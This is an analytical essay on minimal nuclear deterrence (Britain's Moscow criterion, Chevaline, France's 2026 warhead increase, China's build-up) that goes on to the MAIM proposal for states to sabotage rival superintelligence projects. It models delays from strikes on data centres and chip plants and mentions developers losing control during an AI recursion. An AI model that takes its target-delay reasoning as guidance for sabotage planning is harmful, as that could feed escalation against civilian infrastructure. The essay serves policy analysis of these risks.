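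In 1962, the British government's Joint Intelligence Committee ranked Soviet cities by population, economic weight and importance to government and the military. It deliberately left out psychological and political factors, which is strange in a study of deterrence. The committee concluded that losing 20 major cities would be unacceptable to Soviet leaders, and that they would probably see the certain loss of their five largest cities as an unacceptable disadvantage against the United States. This five-city standard became known as the Moscow criterion, after the most important city on the list.

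The five-city argument differs from Gallois's because it relies on Soviet competition with the United States. A Soviet Union without Moscow and Leningrad would still have to compete with an undamaged America, so each lost city would also weaken it in that competition. Britain could therefore set its threshold far below American assured destruction, but only while the Soviet Union had a stronger rival.

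The standard also suited the submarines Britain was about to buy. Each carried 16 Polaris missiles, and in 1965 the defence ministry expected 13 of them to reach their targets, enough to hit Moscow, Leningrad and five or six other cities. One submarine on patrol could meet the five-city standard, and two could meet the 20-city standard. In 1964, the head of the navy used the 20-city figure to argue for a fifth submarine, but the navy did not get it.

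By the early 1970s, planners counted a city as destroyed if half its buildings suffered severe structural damage and half its people died. They called this "breakdown" and lowered the level to 40% by 1978.

In 1972, the Chiefs of Staff gave the criterion a new meaning. They argued that the Soviet Union had shown what it valued most by building missile defences around Moscow, so a British force able to get through those defences could automatically inflict unacceptable damage. Destroying cities elsewhere might be enough, but that would be hard to prove. The argument gave officials a test that engineers could check, but it also meant that any improvement in Moscow's defences would raise Britain's requirement.

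### Chevaline

The British government had known since 1967 that Polaris might need improving to get past those defences. A 1973 assessment put the chance of 12 warheads getting through at between 45% and 88%, depending on how good the defences were. Britain responded with Chevaline, an upgrade that added decoys to Polaris so that the defenders would use up interceptors on false targets.

Missile defences weaken small nuclear forces much more than large ones. A system that can stop 50 warheads stops half of a 100-warhead attack but only 1% of a 5,000-warhead attack. Michael Quinlan, the defence ministry official most involved in nuclear policy, wrote in 1977 that the missile defence system around Moscow could only be meant for countries other than the United States, because the Americans could easily overwhelm it. The system raised the capability Britain needed to deter the Soviet Union but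 had little effect on what the United States needed, so Britain had to spend more to maintain the same threat.

Chevaline entered service in 1982, 15 years after the government recognised the problem. It cost about £1 billion, a figure ministers disclosed to Parliament only in 1980. From 1976, Britain could guarantee the required damage to Moscow only with two submarines on patrol, which it did not always have. In March 1976, the Chief of the Defence Staff recommended either attacking Moscow from the Mediterranean or aiming at 10 other cities. By June, the ministry thought five of those cities would be enough.

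If being able to destroy five undefended cities was enough to deter the Soviet Union, Britain had no clear need for Chevaline, its Polaris upgrade. Denis Healey, the chancellor, and David Owen, the foreign secretary, both questioned the requirement to be able to destroy Moscow. In October 1977, ministers discussed the argument that the Soviet Union would not risk losing its other cities, and could not be sure of stopping every unimproved Polaris missile aimed at Moscow. The counterargument was that Britain could not hide a decision to give up the ability to destroy Moscow, and that admitting it would weaken the whole deterrent. Quinlan thought a temporary gap was tolerable because Soviet leaders would know an upgrade was coming, whereas cancelling it midway would show them that Britain had backed down.

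Britain spent about six years below its own standard without suffering an attack, which makes it harder to believe that a guaranteed strike on Moscow was essential. This doesn't prove that the lower standard was enough, since American and other NATO forces were also deterring the Soviet Union.

### The Duff-Mason report

Ministers asked for a review of the Moscow criterion, and officials turned it into a study of what should replace Polaris. A group under Sir Antony Duff, a senior diplomat, considered how much damage would be enough to deter the Soviet Union. Sir Ronald Mason, the new chief scientific adviser, led the work on weapons. Their combined report of 1978 used two tests of unacceptable damage. The first was Gallois's test of whether the destruction would outweigh the benefits to the Soviet Union of removing Britain from the international scene or taking its resources. The second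 was whether the Soviet Union could still compete with the United States and China afterwards.

Duff's group offered four levels of damage, and Owen proposed a fifth:

| Proposal | Damage threatened |
|---|---|
| Option 1 | Government and military command centres in and around Moscow, including bunkers |
| Option 2 | Breakdown of Moscow, Leningrad and two other large cities |
| Option 3a | Breakdown of 10 cities, not including Moscow |
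| Option 3b | One warhead on each of 30 targets, not including Moscow |
| Owen | One million deaths anywhere in the Soviet Union |

The group considered Option 1 the surest deterrent and Option 3 the least sure, but believed any of the options would be adequate. Option 1 needed about twice as many warheads as any other. It also would not have spared civilians, because most of the bunkers were in or near Moscow and destroying them with ground-level explosions would have produced far more fallout.

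Quinlan thought Owen's figure of a million deaths was about ten times too low. He argued that British planning should take into account the 20 million Soviet deaths in the Second World War. Owen doubted that Soviet leaders would risk even one major city for the "limited prize" of an attack on Britain alone.

Owen's argument was stronger. The wartime deaths show how much the Soviet Union could endure when Germany invaded it and the alternative was defeat. A Soviet leader deciding whether to attack Britain could have done nothing instead, and would probably have been willing to accept far fewer than 20 million deaths for Britain.

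When ministers finally discussed the report in December 1978, they found all of Duff's options "unnecessarily exacting" and thought that threatening fewer than 10 cities, without Moscow, might be enough. They nevertheless agreed to approach President Carter about buying American missiles. Margaret Thatcher's government chose the Trident C4 missile in December 1979 and switched to the larger, more accurate D5 in 1982. According to Ainslie, her ministers do not appear to have settled on the damage criteria when they chose the C4.

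### Suicide, survival and the budget

The most obvious objection to a small deterrent is that using it would be suicidal. A French president who fired at Moscow as Soviet tanks crossed the Rhine could expect the Soviet Union to destroy France, whereas most French people would survive a surrender. Gallois replied that a democracy can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation only for an absolutely vital cause, such as its own survival, so a French threat to defend France was more believable than an American promise to do so. Other French strategists suggested that the Soviet Union might hold back even after a French strike, because it would not want to destroy the country it was trying to capture. That seems optimistic if the strike had just destroyed Moscow.

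A better reply is that, by the same formula, even a small chance of retaliation is enough if the damage would be great enough.

Quinlan raised the same objection to Owen's lower figure. In a passage quoted in Defence IQ's *Trident Strike Needed 'To Kill 10M Russians'*, he doubted that Soviet leaders would expect a country to choose "incineration rather than subjugation" to inflict so modest a strike. A heavier strike would not have made incineration more attractive to Britain, but it would have made up for a low chance of retaliation by increasing the damage if Britain did retaliate. That is a good argument for a higher figure, though it does not show how high the figure should be.

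French doctrine also provides for a nuclear warning shot, which France would not repeat, to show that the conflict has changed in nature. This gives the president an option between surrender and all-out retaliation, but it also gives the enemy a chance to test whether France would carry out the larger threat.

A small force may not survive a first strike. Britain and France both relied mainly on submarines, and France has kept at least one at sea continuously since the 1970s. With only one boat on patrol, an enemy that finds it can destroy the whole force at sea. If an enemy has a 10% chance of finding each submarine, adding a second cuts the chance of losing every boat on patrol to 1%, provided the two risks are independent. A breakthrough in tracking submarines would threaten both boats at once, so a second boat protects better against accidents and bad luck than against new technology.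 A Treasury official made a similar point, writing that "the bigger the force, the larger the white elephant." The navy had wanted a fifth Trident submarine, but Britain built four.

France also had land-based missiles at known sites on the Plateau d'Albion until 1996. French strategists argued that destroying them would take such a heavy attack on French soil that France would certainly retaliate with its other forces. They made this argument later, as France had originally developed the missiles as a stopgap until its submarines were ready.

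The hardest objection to answer is that Britain fitted its criteria to the force it could afford. Ainslie was an anti-nuclear campaigner, but much of his evidence comes from officials. Quinlan later admitted that planners had mostly looked at what an existing or intended force could do and then asked whether that was enough. In 1977, before Duff's group met, the navy had already decided that Trident C4 was the best replacement for Polaris. Officials then kept Duff's report from Owen and Healey for six months, partly because its finding that Moscow was not essential would have undermined the case for Chevaline. In 1979, one civil servant complained of a colleague's draft that "the game now appears to be to blur all distinctions."

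A government that sets its own threshold has an incentive to find that the weapons it already wants are just enough, so outsiders should treat such a finding with suspicion. Britain's approach was still partly defensible. Nobody could have calculated exactly how much damage would change Soviet leaders' minds, and if several levels would probably deter, it was reasonable to choose one the country could afford. Britain also kept to its criterion at some expense, paying for Chevaline when it could have declared cities other than Moscow sufficient.

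### France's 2026 increase

On 2 March 2026, at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany, President Macron announced that he had ordered the first increase in the number of French nuclear warheads since 1992 and that France would stop publishing figures for its arsenal (Macron, 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*). The arsenal had been below 300 warheads since 2008, about half its Cold War peak, according to the French defence ministry's *La dissuasion nucléaire française*.

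Macron gave four reasons: improving defences, emerging regional powers, possible coordination between adversaries, and the spread of nuclear weapons. He rejected an arms race and said that France did not need to match its adversaries' arsenals in size. But any adversary, or combination of adversaries, must be certain of suffering damage from which it would not recover. The concern about defences is the same one that led Britain to develop Chevaline. Macron's standard is much more demanding than Gallois's, because a country can lose far more than France is worth to it and still recover.

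Fried sees the increase as a possible reinterpretation, "if not a quiet erosion", of strict sufficiency, the French principle of keeping the smallest arsenal that can credibly deter. The French defence ministry still describes the arsenal as sufficient and rejects parity. Now that the total is secret, outsiders can't judge whether the increase is proportionate to Macron's reasons for it.

Macron also introduced "forward deterrence", which involves eight European partners, including Britain, Germany and Poland. In practice, according to OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026), this would mean allied participation in French nuclear exercises, overflights, and temporary deployments of French strategic aircraft to allied territory. Spreading aircraft across the continent would make them harder to destroy in a first strike. However, only the French president would decide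 whether to use nuclear weapons, and Macron ruled out a formal guarantee to the partners.

By Gallois's logic, protecting more countries gives an attacker more to gain, while an enemy may doubt that France would risk destruction for any of them. Both would call for a larger threat, though Macron did not give this as a reason for the increase. Fayet (2026) reports in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* that European partners received the speech well. Fried is more doubtful about what they gained, noting that Poland and the Baltic states have no more tangible guarantee than before.

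### China's small force and its expansion

China also relied on a small retaliatory force against much larger rivals. After its first nuclear test in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept no more than a few hundred warheads. It counted on an attacker's doubt that a first strike could find every Chinese missile, and on the damage that even a few surviving missiles would do. It did not publish a list of target cities or a required number of deaths.

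China's nuclear force has since grown quickly. The US Defense Department estimated its stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and at more than 600 by 2024, and expected it to pass 1,000 by 2030. In his speech, Macron said China was on a forced march to catch up with the United States.

The growth of China's arsenal could mean that China has abandoned its old standard and now wants parity, or the ability to fight a limited nuclear war. It could also mean that the old standard now takes more warheads to meet. Suppose China wants to be able to deliver 50 warheads in retaliation. If half its force would survive an attack and four-fifths of the survivors would get through, it needs 125. If better American sensors and missiles cut survival to one-fifth, and better defences let only half the survivors through, it needs 500. China would then have to quadruple its arsenal to make the same threat,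 and a rival counting warheads could easily mistake this for a bid for parity.

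## Threats to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project

The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would have states threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it can produce a superintelligence. British and French nuclear planners, by contrast, asked what they could destroy after an attack. A country with fairly weak AI could make the MAIM threat if it could disable the stronger country's project. How much sabotage is enough depends on how much time the stronger country would lose and what it could still gain afterwards.

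### From fear of a monopoly to a threat

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) imagine that only one state has superintelligence, giving it superhuman AI scientists and engineers. It could develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence. Strategists call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

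A lead like that could open quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their successors. If one country starts a recursion, a gap of only months between it and a rival might grow much larger by the time the recursion ends. The developers might also lose control of the systems, which would endanger their allies as well as their enemies.

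Promises would not remove the fear. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. The same reasoning applies to the United States. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article in TIME by the MAIM authors, argues that if Beijing pulled ahead and was close to superintelligence, Washington might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres.

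Finally, the project has to be vulnerable. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. The chips come from a fragile supply chain, and in 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most AI labs "remarkably lax". A state could start with covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, at the extreme, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting low on this escalation ladder gives the rival a chance to back down.

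Retaliating after a rival has built superintelligence might be impossible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, models a race whose loser has no second strike. MAIM therefore relies on preemption. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, since a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it.

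A weaker country can threaten to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project without having advanced AI of its own. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI. This looks like Gallois's deterrence of the strong by the weak, but French missiles threatened a fixed set of cities, whereas a saboteur has to disable data centres, and the rival can keep building more. The capability that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) requires therefore grows with the rival's AI industry, much as counterforce requires more weapons when the enemy's arsenal grows.

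### How much delay is enough

The deterrence inequality still applies, with the racing state in the attacker's place. Let $V$ be the value of winning the race alone, compared with holding back. If a rival sabotages the project, the racing state suffers damage $K$ but keeps some chance $q$ of winning anyway. Its net loss is $K - qV$, so racing stops paying when

$$R \ge \frac{V}{V + K - qV},$$

where $R$ is the chance that the rival carries out its threat.

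Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the racing state and sabotage would do 20 in damage. If sabotage would end the project for good, the threat deters once the chance of sabotage reaches 83%. If the state would still have a 10% chance of winning after sabotage, the chance of sabotage must reach 91%. If it would still have a 20% chance, sabotage must be certain. Above 20%, the threat fails to deter because the state expects to gain even if the sabotage goes ahead.

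The length of the delay affects $q$, the chance of winning anyway. A one-year delay halves a two-year lead, and a three-year delay eliminates it, if the rival keeps working undisturbed. But the leading country could sabotage its rival in return, and if both lose three years, it regains its two-year lead.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to frontier AI development, describes tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Both projects continued, but more slowly. The critique's author had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped development, though he acknowledged that the sample was small.

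A delay that leaves the racing state's lead intact only slightly reduces the value of the prize. If a government discounts the future at 5% a year, a permanent advantage that arrives three years late is worth about 14% less. If the prize is worth 100 without a delay, the sabotage would also have to do about 86 worth of damage to deter the government from racing. A threat of delay is therefore sufficient only if the delay would outlast the lead or come with enough damage to outweigh the delayed prize.

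### Turning destroyed hardware into lost time

A quantitative model of strikes on compute, the processing hardware and processing time used to train and run AI, gives some idea of how long the delay might be. It works in four steps:

1. Choose an AI system to prevent, such as one that outperforms human AI researchers, and estimate how much "effective compute" it would take to train. Effective compute includes software progress: if a better algorithm halves the calculations needed, the same chips count double.
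2. Project how much compute the United States and China will have and how many data centres will hold most of it. China starts with about 14% of the world's compute and falls to 9% by the time of the strikes, on the assumption that other countries partly close off its imports, smuggling and remote access.
3. Estimate software progress from compute, since researchers need chips to run experiments.
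4. Remove some of the compute, run the projection again, and see how much later the system arrives.

In this model, destroying data centres alone achieves surprisingly little. Even the loss of 90% of a country's compute barely changes the date, because each year's new chips add more than the last year's did. A much simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a country's compute triples every year, software stays the same, and an attacker destroys 90% of the chips in data centres, 90% of future chip production, or both. The delay depends on how far away the dangerous system was:

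| What the attacker destroys | System 3 months away | System 1 year away | System 2 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 6 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Chip production | 13 months | 21 months | 24 months |
| Both | 25 months | 25 months | 25 months |

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and is due to reach 300 in a year. If it lost nine-tenths of its data centres now, it would still reach 210, because it would add the planned 200 units to the 10 it had left. Losing the factories that make the hardware would set the country back more, but the effect would be smaller if the dangerous system were close to completion, because most of the hardware it needs would already be in place.

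The full model shows the same pattern. Attacks on the supply chain cause a peak delay almost ten times as long as attacks on data centres. There are only about ten leading plants for making and packaging advanced chips, and the modelled attacks target those run by TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China. Supply chain attacks lose much of their effect as superintelligence gets closer. Attacking the supply chain and data centres together adds little to the peak delay, but it stays effective for longer.

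The longest delays come from sustained attacks, in which the attacker destroys 90% of existing compute, attacks the supply chain, and then destroys 90% of the new compute that comes online each month. If chip production has also fallen by 90%, only about 1% of the planned chips remain in use. The model suggests that strikes would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years.

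How much an attack slows the defender depends heavily on how the defender uses its surviving chips. Before an attack, a country's compute is spread across many companies, which use much of it to serve customers. Afterwards, the government could give nine-tenths of the surviving compute to the leading AI company, entirely for research. In the model, this nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. For example, if the leading company had a quarter of the country's compute and an attack destroyed 70% of the total, nine-tenths of the remainder would give the company 27% of the original total, slightly more than before. An attack on the supply chain alone could speed the leading company up if it frightened the government into pooling the country's chips.

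Two other assumptions could make the estimated delays too short. The model assumes that the defender keeps building on its original schedule whatever the cost, but private investors might be reluctant to fund replacements for data centres that a foreign power had bombed. It also assumes that AI speeds up software research so much that better algorithms soon make up for missing chips. If this effect is weak, the loss of hardware would cause a longer delay. The model covers only compute, so it leaves out the effects of losing researchers, electricity or trust in the software.

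Physical strikes, however, would be hardest for the weaker side, which has the most reason to want them. The model measures delay by the share of compute destroyed, but doesn't account for whether an attacker could destroy that much. Even on a conservative count, an attack would involve several dozen sites, some of which might have several buildings to hit separately. This would be very hard for the United States to do to China, and close to impossible for China, the weaker side, to do to the United States, which has more data centres and is a long way from most Chinese forces. Chinese AI companies also depend on chips made in Taiwan, so an attack on the American supply chain would damage China's own.

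### Deterrence or postponement

Whether the threat of a three-year delay is enough to deter a rival depends on the size of the lead. If the United States and China are only months apart, as some of MAIM's critics believe, a three-year delay to one side's project would let the other win, and no government would start a race on those terms. This holds only if the delay is one-sided, and a nuclear power that has just lost its data centres to missiles would probably attack its rival's too. A government that expects to keep its lead after both sides sabotage each other, and to hold the resulting advantage permanently, has little reason to stop, because a delay of a few years would only postpone that advantage.

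MIRI reaches much the same conclusion. If leaders believe they must either dominate the world or be dominated, the threat of a delay is too weak to deter them. The saboteur would have to threaten wider harm, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. That turns deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, which is usually less stable and more likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival races on. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research. If other states tied their threats to the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, the rival might choose safer ones. If it pressed ahead despite mild sabotage, it would also reveal its intentions, and other states could prepare. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

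This is a sensible aim, but slowing a race is a lower standard than deterring one. The value of the extra years also depends on how a state gains them. After an air attack, the victim would probably move its research into protected sites under military control and become less willing to negotiate. It would also have a new reason to use superintelligence against the attacker if it won the race. A cyberattack that delayed the project by six months might leave more room for a deal than an air attack that delayed it by three years. The model has no estimates for cyberattacks or economic pressure, so nobody knows how much delay the less dangerous steps on the ladder could cause.

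### Red lines

A threat also needs a red line that triggers it. MIRI's critique lists seven conditions for deterrence, and the first three concern this line: a rival must be unable to do the dangerous thing without crossing it, and other states must be able to monitor it and to communicate it clearly. MIRI regards the lack of such a line as MAIM's biggest problem.

Hendrycks and Khoja's main candidate for a red line is a recursion in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. MIRI objects that this leaves almost no margin for error, because a system that companies use to write ordinary software could soon be doing AI research. Research would also become automated gradually, as AI systems speed up human researchers a little more each year, so a government could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Foreign governments would have to judge this progress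 from outside, when even developers find it hard to predict what their next model will be able to do. A model can also improve considerably after its main training is over.

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, suggests that the threat of sabotage could give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it. It could instead threaten to attack something else unless its rival lets inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, and states have good reason to resist blackmail.

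*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), also from MIRI, describes a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, in which countries keep their AI at a low level because each expects the others to interfere if it goes further. The regime is stable only if countries can detect and stop a forbidden project within its breakout time, the time a country needs to get past the permitted level in secret. If a rival needs three months to notice, two to decide and one to act, it can stop a recursion that takes a year but not one that takes six weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the step from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. According to the earlier MIRI critique, a recursion could plausibly be too fast to stop. No fully automated recursion has happened yet, so neither estimate has been tested.

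Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly what would make NATO shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew NATO would never do so.

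These examples are good evidence that a state can be vague about its response, but weaker evidence that it can be vague about whether the provocation has happened. Blackouts are obvious, and radar can detect an aircraft. It is harder to establish that a foreign laboratory's research has become 90% automatic, because that depends on definitions as well as evidence, and officials who disagree about it will find it hard to order an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state can use mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. That would work if the rival recognised the sabotage as a warning, but it may mistake a covert operation for a fault.

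MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres, both of which are easier to monitor than software. In the strike model, attacks on chip factories also work best before most of the hardware is in place, which is another reason to act early. But early on there is little evidence of danger, and the threat would fall on a large commercial industry that mostly serves ordinary customers. Leaders who hesitate to bomb a data centre just before superintelligence would surely be more reluctant to bomb a chip factory years earlier.

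Barnett and Scher suggest lengthening the breakout time instead, by having countries jointly dismantle data centres and chip plants. They compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the signatories scrapped existing ships. They recognise that with enough of these measures, the regime begins to look like an international agreement to restrict AI, which is the outcome they prefer.

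### Would China expect to be disempowered?

A state will risk sabotage only if it fears something worse. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks MAIM into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and says how likely he thinks each is if the ones before it are true:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
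| China expects to lose its government or its great-power status if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
| China's attacks then delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China may fear American retaliation |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | Washington may think China is bluffing |

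Multiplying the three probabilities, which are one analyst's judgements, gives about 25%. The second claim is an odd fit for a theory of deterrence, because Delaney counts it as true only if Chinese attacks delay the American project. If the United States expected those attacks and never started racing, deterrence would have worked perfectly, but the claim would be false. Delaney mentions this possibility, which suggests that 25% is too low an estimate of how often the threat would work. On the other hand, a six-month delay followed by renewed racing would not be much of a success.

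Delaney thinks China would see the danger because it has capable intelligence services, American labs probably can't keep their progress secret, and an intelligence explosion would probably take long enough to notice. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders could therefore know accurately what American labs are doing and still misjudge what it would lead to.

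Delaney also argues that China's independence depends on the gap between American and Chinese AI, rather than on either reaching a particular level. If the United States reached superintelligence a week before China, little would change, and if Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, China has little to fear. Relative capability therefore matters even in a theory that seemed to require only the ability to disable a rival's project. A saboteur has to decide how large a gap it can tolerate, which depends on its other defences, above all its nuclear weapons.

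It also gives China an alternative to sabotage. China could try to keep up by copying American methods or stealing the models themselves, which might prevent a dangerous lead from ever opening. Delaney doubts this would be enough, because with fewer chips China could not make as much use of the same model. By this logic, anything that widens the gap, including American controls on chip exports, gives China more reason to consider sabotage.

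*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) stresses that before a rival risked a war, it would have to believe that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If Chinese leaders gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, they would put the chance of disaster at 12.5%. If sabotage would halve that chance, and they considered a major war just as bad, sabotage would make sense only if it raised the risk of war by less than 6.25 percentage points.

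American reassurance could lower the figure further. If China's estimate of the third chance fell from 50% to 20%, sabotage would justify only 2.5 percentage points of extra war risk. Patell and Guest call this strategy "restraint", and they criticise Hendrycks and Khoja for dismissing trust without considering whether a state could build it.

Breaking a promise of restraint may have less serious consequences for the United States once it is far stronger than everyone else, and a future president may want different things from the one who made the promise. Delaney considers having developers instruct an AI not to help overthrow foreign governments, but he thinks the United States might be reluctant to limit itself in this way. Patell and Guest concede that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was already certain of all three dangers. Their argument is strongest for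 a rival that is unsure, as China is likely to be for some time.

### Escalation

China would also have to consider that an attack on American soil, even one aimed only at data centres, could provoke fierce retaliation, especially if Washington had publicly promised it. An attack on data centres would be hard to keep limited because they serve the whole economy as well as AI research. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that data centres that train or run military AI could become targets, as airfields and missile silos were in the Cold War. A state could mistake a rival's attack for the start of a general war, even if the rival meant only to delay a research project.

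Delaney's third claim concerns whether the United States would retaliate or give way. He thinks most Americans care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, and that a deal in which both countries slow down would meet most American goals. China could make such a deal easier by limiting its own projects too. If it sabotaged American AI while racing ahead, the United States would be much more likely to escalate. American leaders might also think that giving in looks weak, or that their research could continue in underground sites.

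As precedents for sabotage, Barnett and Scher cite Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and later cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. These cases show that states will act to stop a rival from getting a dangerous technology, but they are weaker evidence of how a superpower would respond. Nazi Germany was already at war with the countries that sabotaged it, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to threaten the United States with. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under their Threat of Sabotage regime as high, the same rating they give to a race by the American government to control AI alone.

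Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early, and that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is more coercive than an attempt to stop it. They add that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. They think a clear ladder of responses and better communication would reduce the danger.

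The fear of a rival's monopoly does not come from MAIM, and better communication would help in almost any version of the race. But under MAIM, besides communicating, governments would have to prepare attacks on each other's infrastructure and leave their own exposed, and those preparations could cause alarm in a crisis that might otherwise have passed. It would be fairer to compare MAIM with other ways of managing the same fear, such as restraint or a verified agreement, than with a race in which governments make no attempt to manage it.

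### Safe from criminals, open to rivals

MAIM works only if data centres stay vulnerable, but almost everyone also wants to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and criminals. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a commentary by MAIM's authors, distinguishes denying compute to terrorists from denying it to powerful states, and concentrates on terrorists. Barnett and Scher write that meeting both aims requires security strong enough to stop non-state groups from stealing a model, but weak enough for foreign governments to watch the project and sabotage it.

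It would be hard to keep security weak enough for a rival state to breach but strong enough to keep criminals out. A flaw that lets in a foreign intelligence service may also let in a criminal group that discovers it or buys knowledge of it. Companies repair flaws when they find them, so each act of sabotage makes the next one harder. Barnett and Scher ask whether saboteurs might eventually run out of methods, which would make the regime unstable.

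It is easier to leave a project vulnerable only to states when the vulnerability is physical. A missile can hit a data centre that has excellent network security, and criminal gangs do not have long-range missiles. A country could therefore protect its models from thieves while remaining exposed to a rival's armed forces. But strong network security would also remove the mildest threats a rival could make, leaving those most likely to start a war.

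Delaney therefore advises supporters of MAIM not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor the work and interfere without using missiles. They should also build data centres in remote places, away from critical civilian and military sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Those who would rather see the United States race ahead should instead protect data centres in advance and learn to spread training across many sites.

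Countries have agreed to stay vulnerable before. Barnett and Scher cite the ABM Treaty, which left each superpower open to the other's second strike. Limiting missile defences did not make everyday crime easier, but weak network security exposes a company to theft every day, all to preserve a sabotage threat that its government may never have to face. Weak security is also difficult to verify. Satellites could count large radars and missile launchers, but a state may have to break into a rival's network to learn how well protected it is.

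Inspections could ease part of the conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to develop ways to verify where AI chips are and to inspect data centres with the help of AI. If rivals could learn enough from inspections, companies could improve their security without making foreign governments suspect a secret project. Rivals would still need a way to stop a project that broke the rules. Barnett and Scher ask what the "palatable and viable version" of rivals planting bombs under each other's data centres would be, and leave the question for future research.

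## How far behind in AI a nuclear-armed state can fall

A country whose nuclear weapons can survive any attack may not need to match or sabotage its rival's AI. But that AI might help the rival find and destroy those weapons and shoot down any it missed. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a large AI lead could make this possible by the mid-2030s. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think nuclear deterrence will probably hold, although very fast progress in AI could change their minds.

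### Six obstacles to a disarming strike

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things an attacker would have to do:

1. Stop the defender from launching on warning, which means firing its missiles before the incoming ones land.
2. Find every missile submarine at sea and destroy them all within minutes.
3. Find and destroy the mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry missiles.
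4. Destroy the missile silos, each of which takes nearly a direct hit.
5. Intercept any missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale argues that all of these are physically possible, but that doing them all at the necessary scale has always cost too much. He expects AI to make three of them much easier by automating most of the engineering. Large fleets of satellites could search for submarines, using radar to detect their wakes and lasers to see up to 200 metres below the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could hit missiles soon after launch. More accurate warheads could destroy silos with much smaller explosions, cutting the likely deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Fewer deaths might weaken a leader's moral objections to a first strike, but would not reduce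 the fear of retaliation.

A surprise attack in peacetime would be the easiest to carry out. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons. The attacker would know where almost all of their nuclear forces were, except for a handful of submarines.

### The price of an interceptor

Pimpale's economic argument is about the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of an interceptor with the cost of the missile it stops. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so defence is far more expensive than attack. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, defence would become much cheaper than attack.

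However, the example needs a hundredfold fall in price, and Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold fall. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Equal prices would still be a big improvement for the country with the AI lead, especially if it was also much richer, but the interceptor would not be cheaper than the missile.

The example also assumes that one interceptor is enough to stop one missile. Current American interceptors each have about a 55% chance of stopping a warhead, so it takes four to reach 96%, if their failures are independent. A submarine-launched missile can carry up to eight warheads. The table shows what it would cost to stop one missile at each price:

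| Price of an interceptor | One per missile | Four per missile | Four for each of eight warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $40 million | $320 million |
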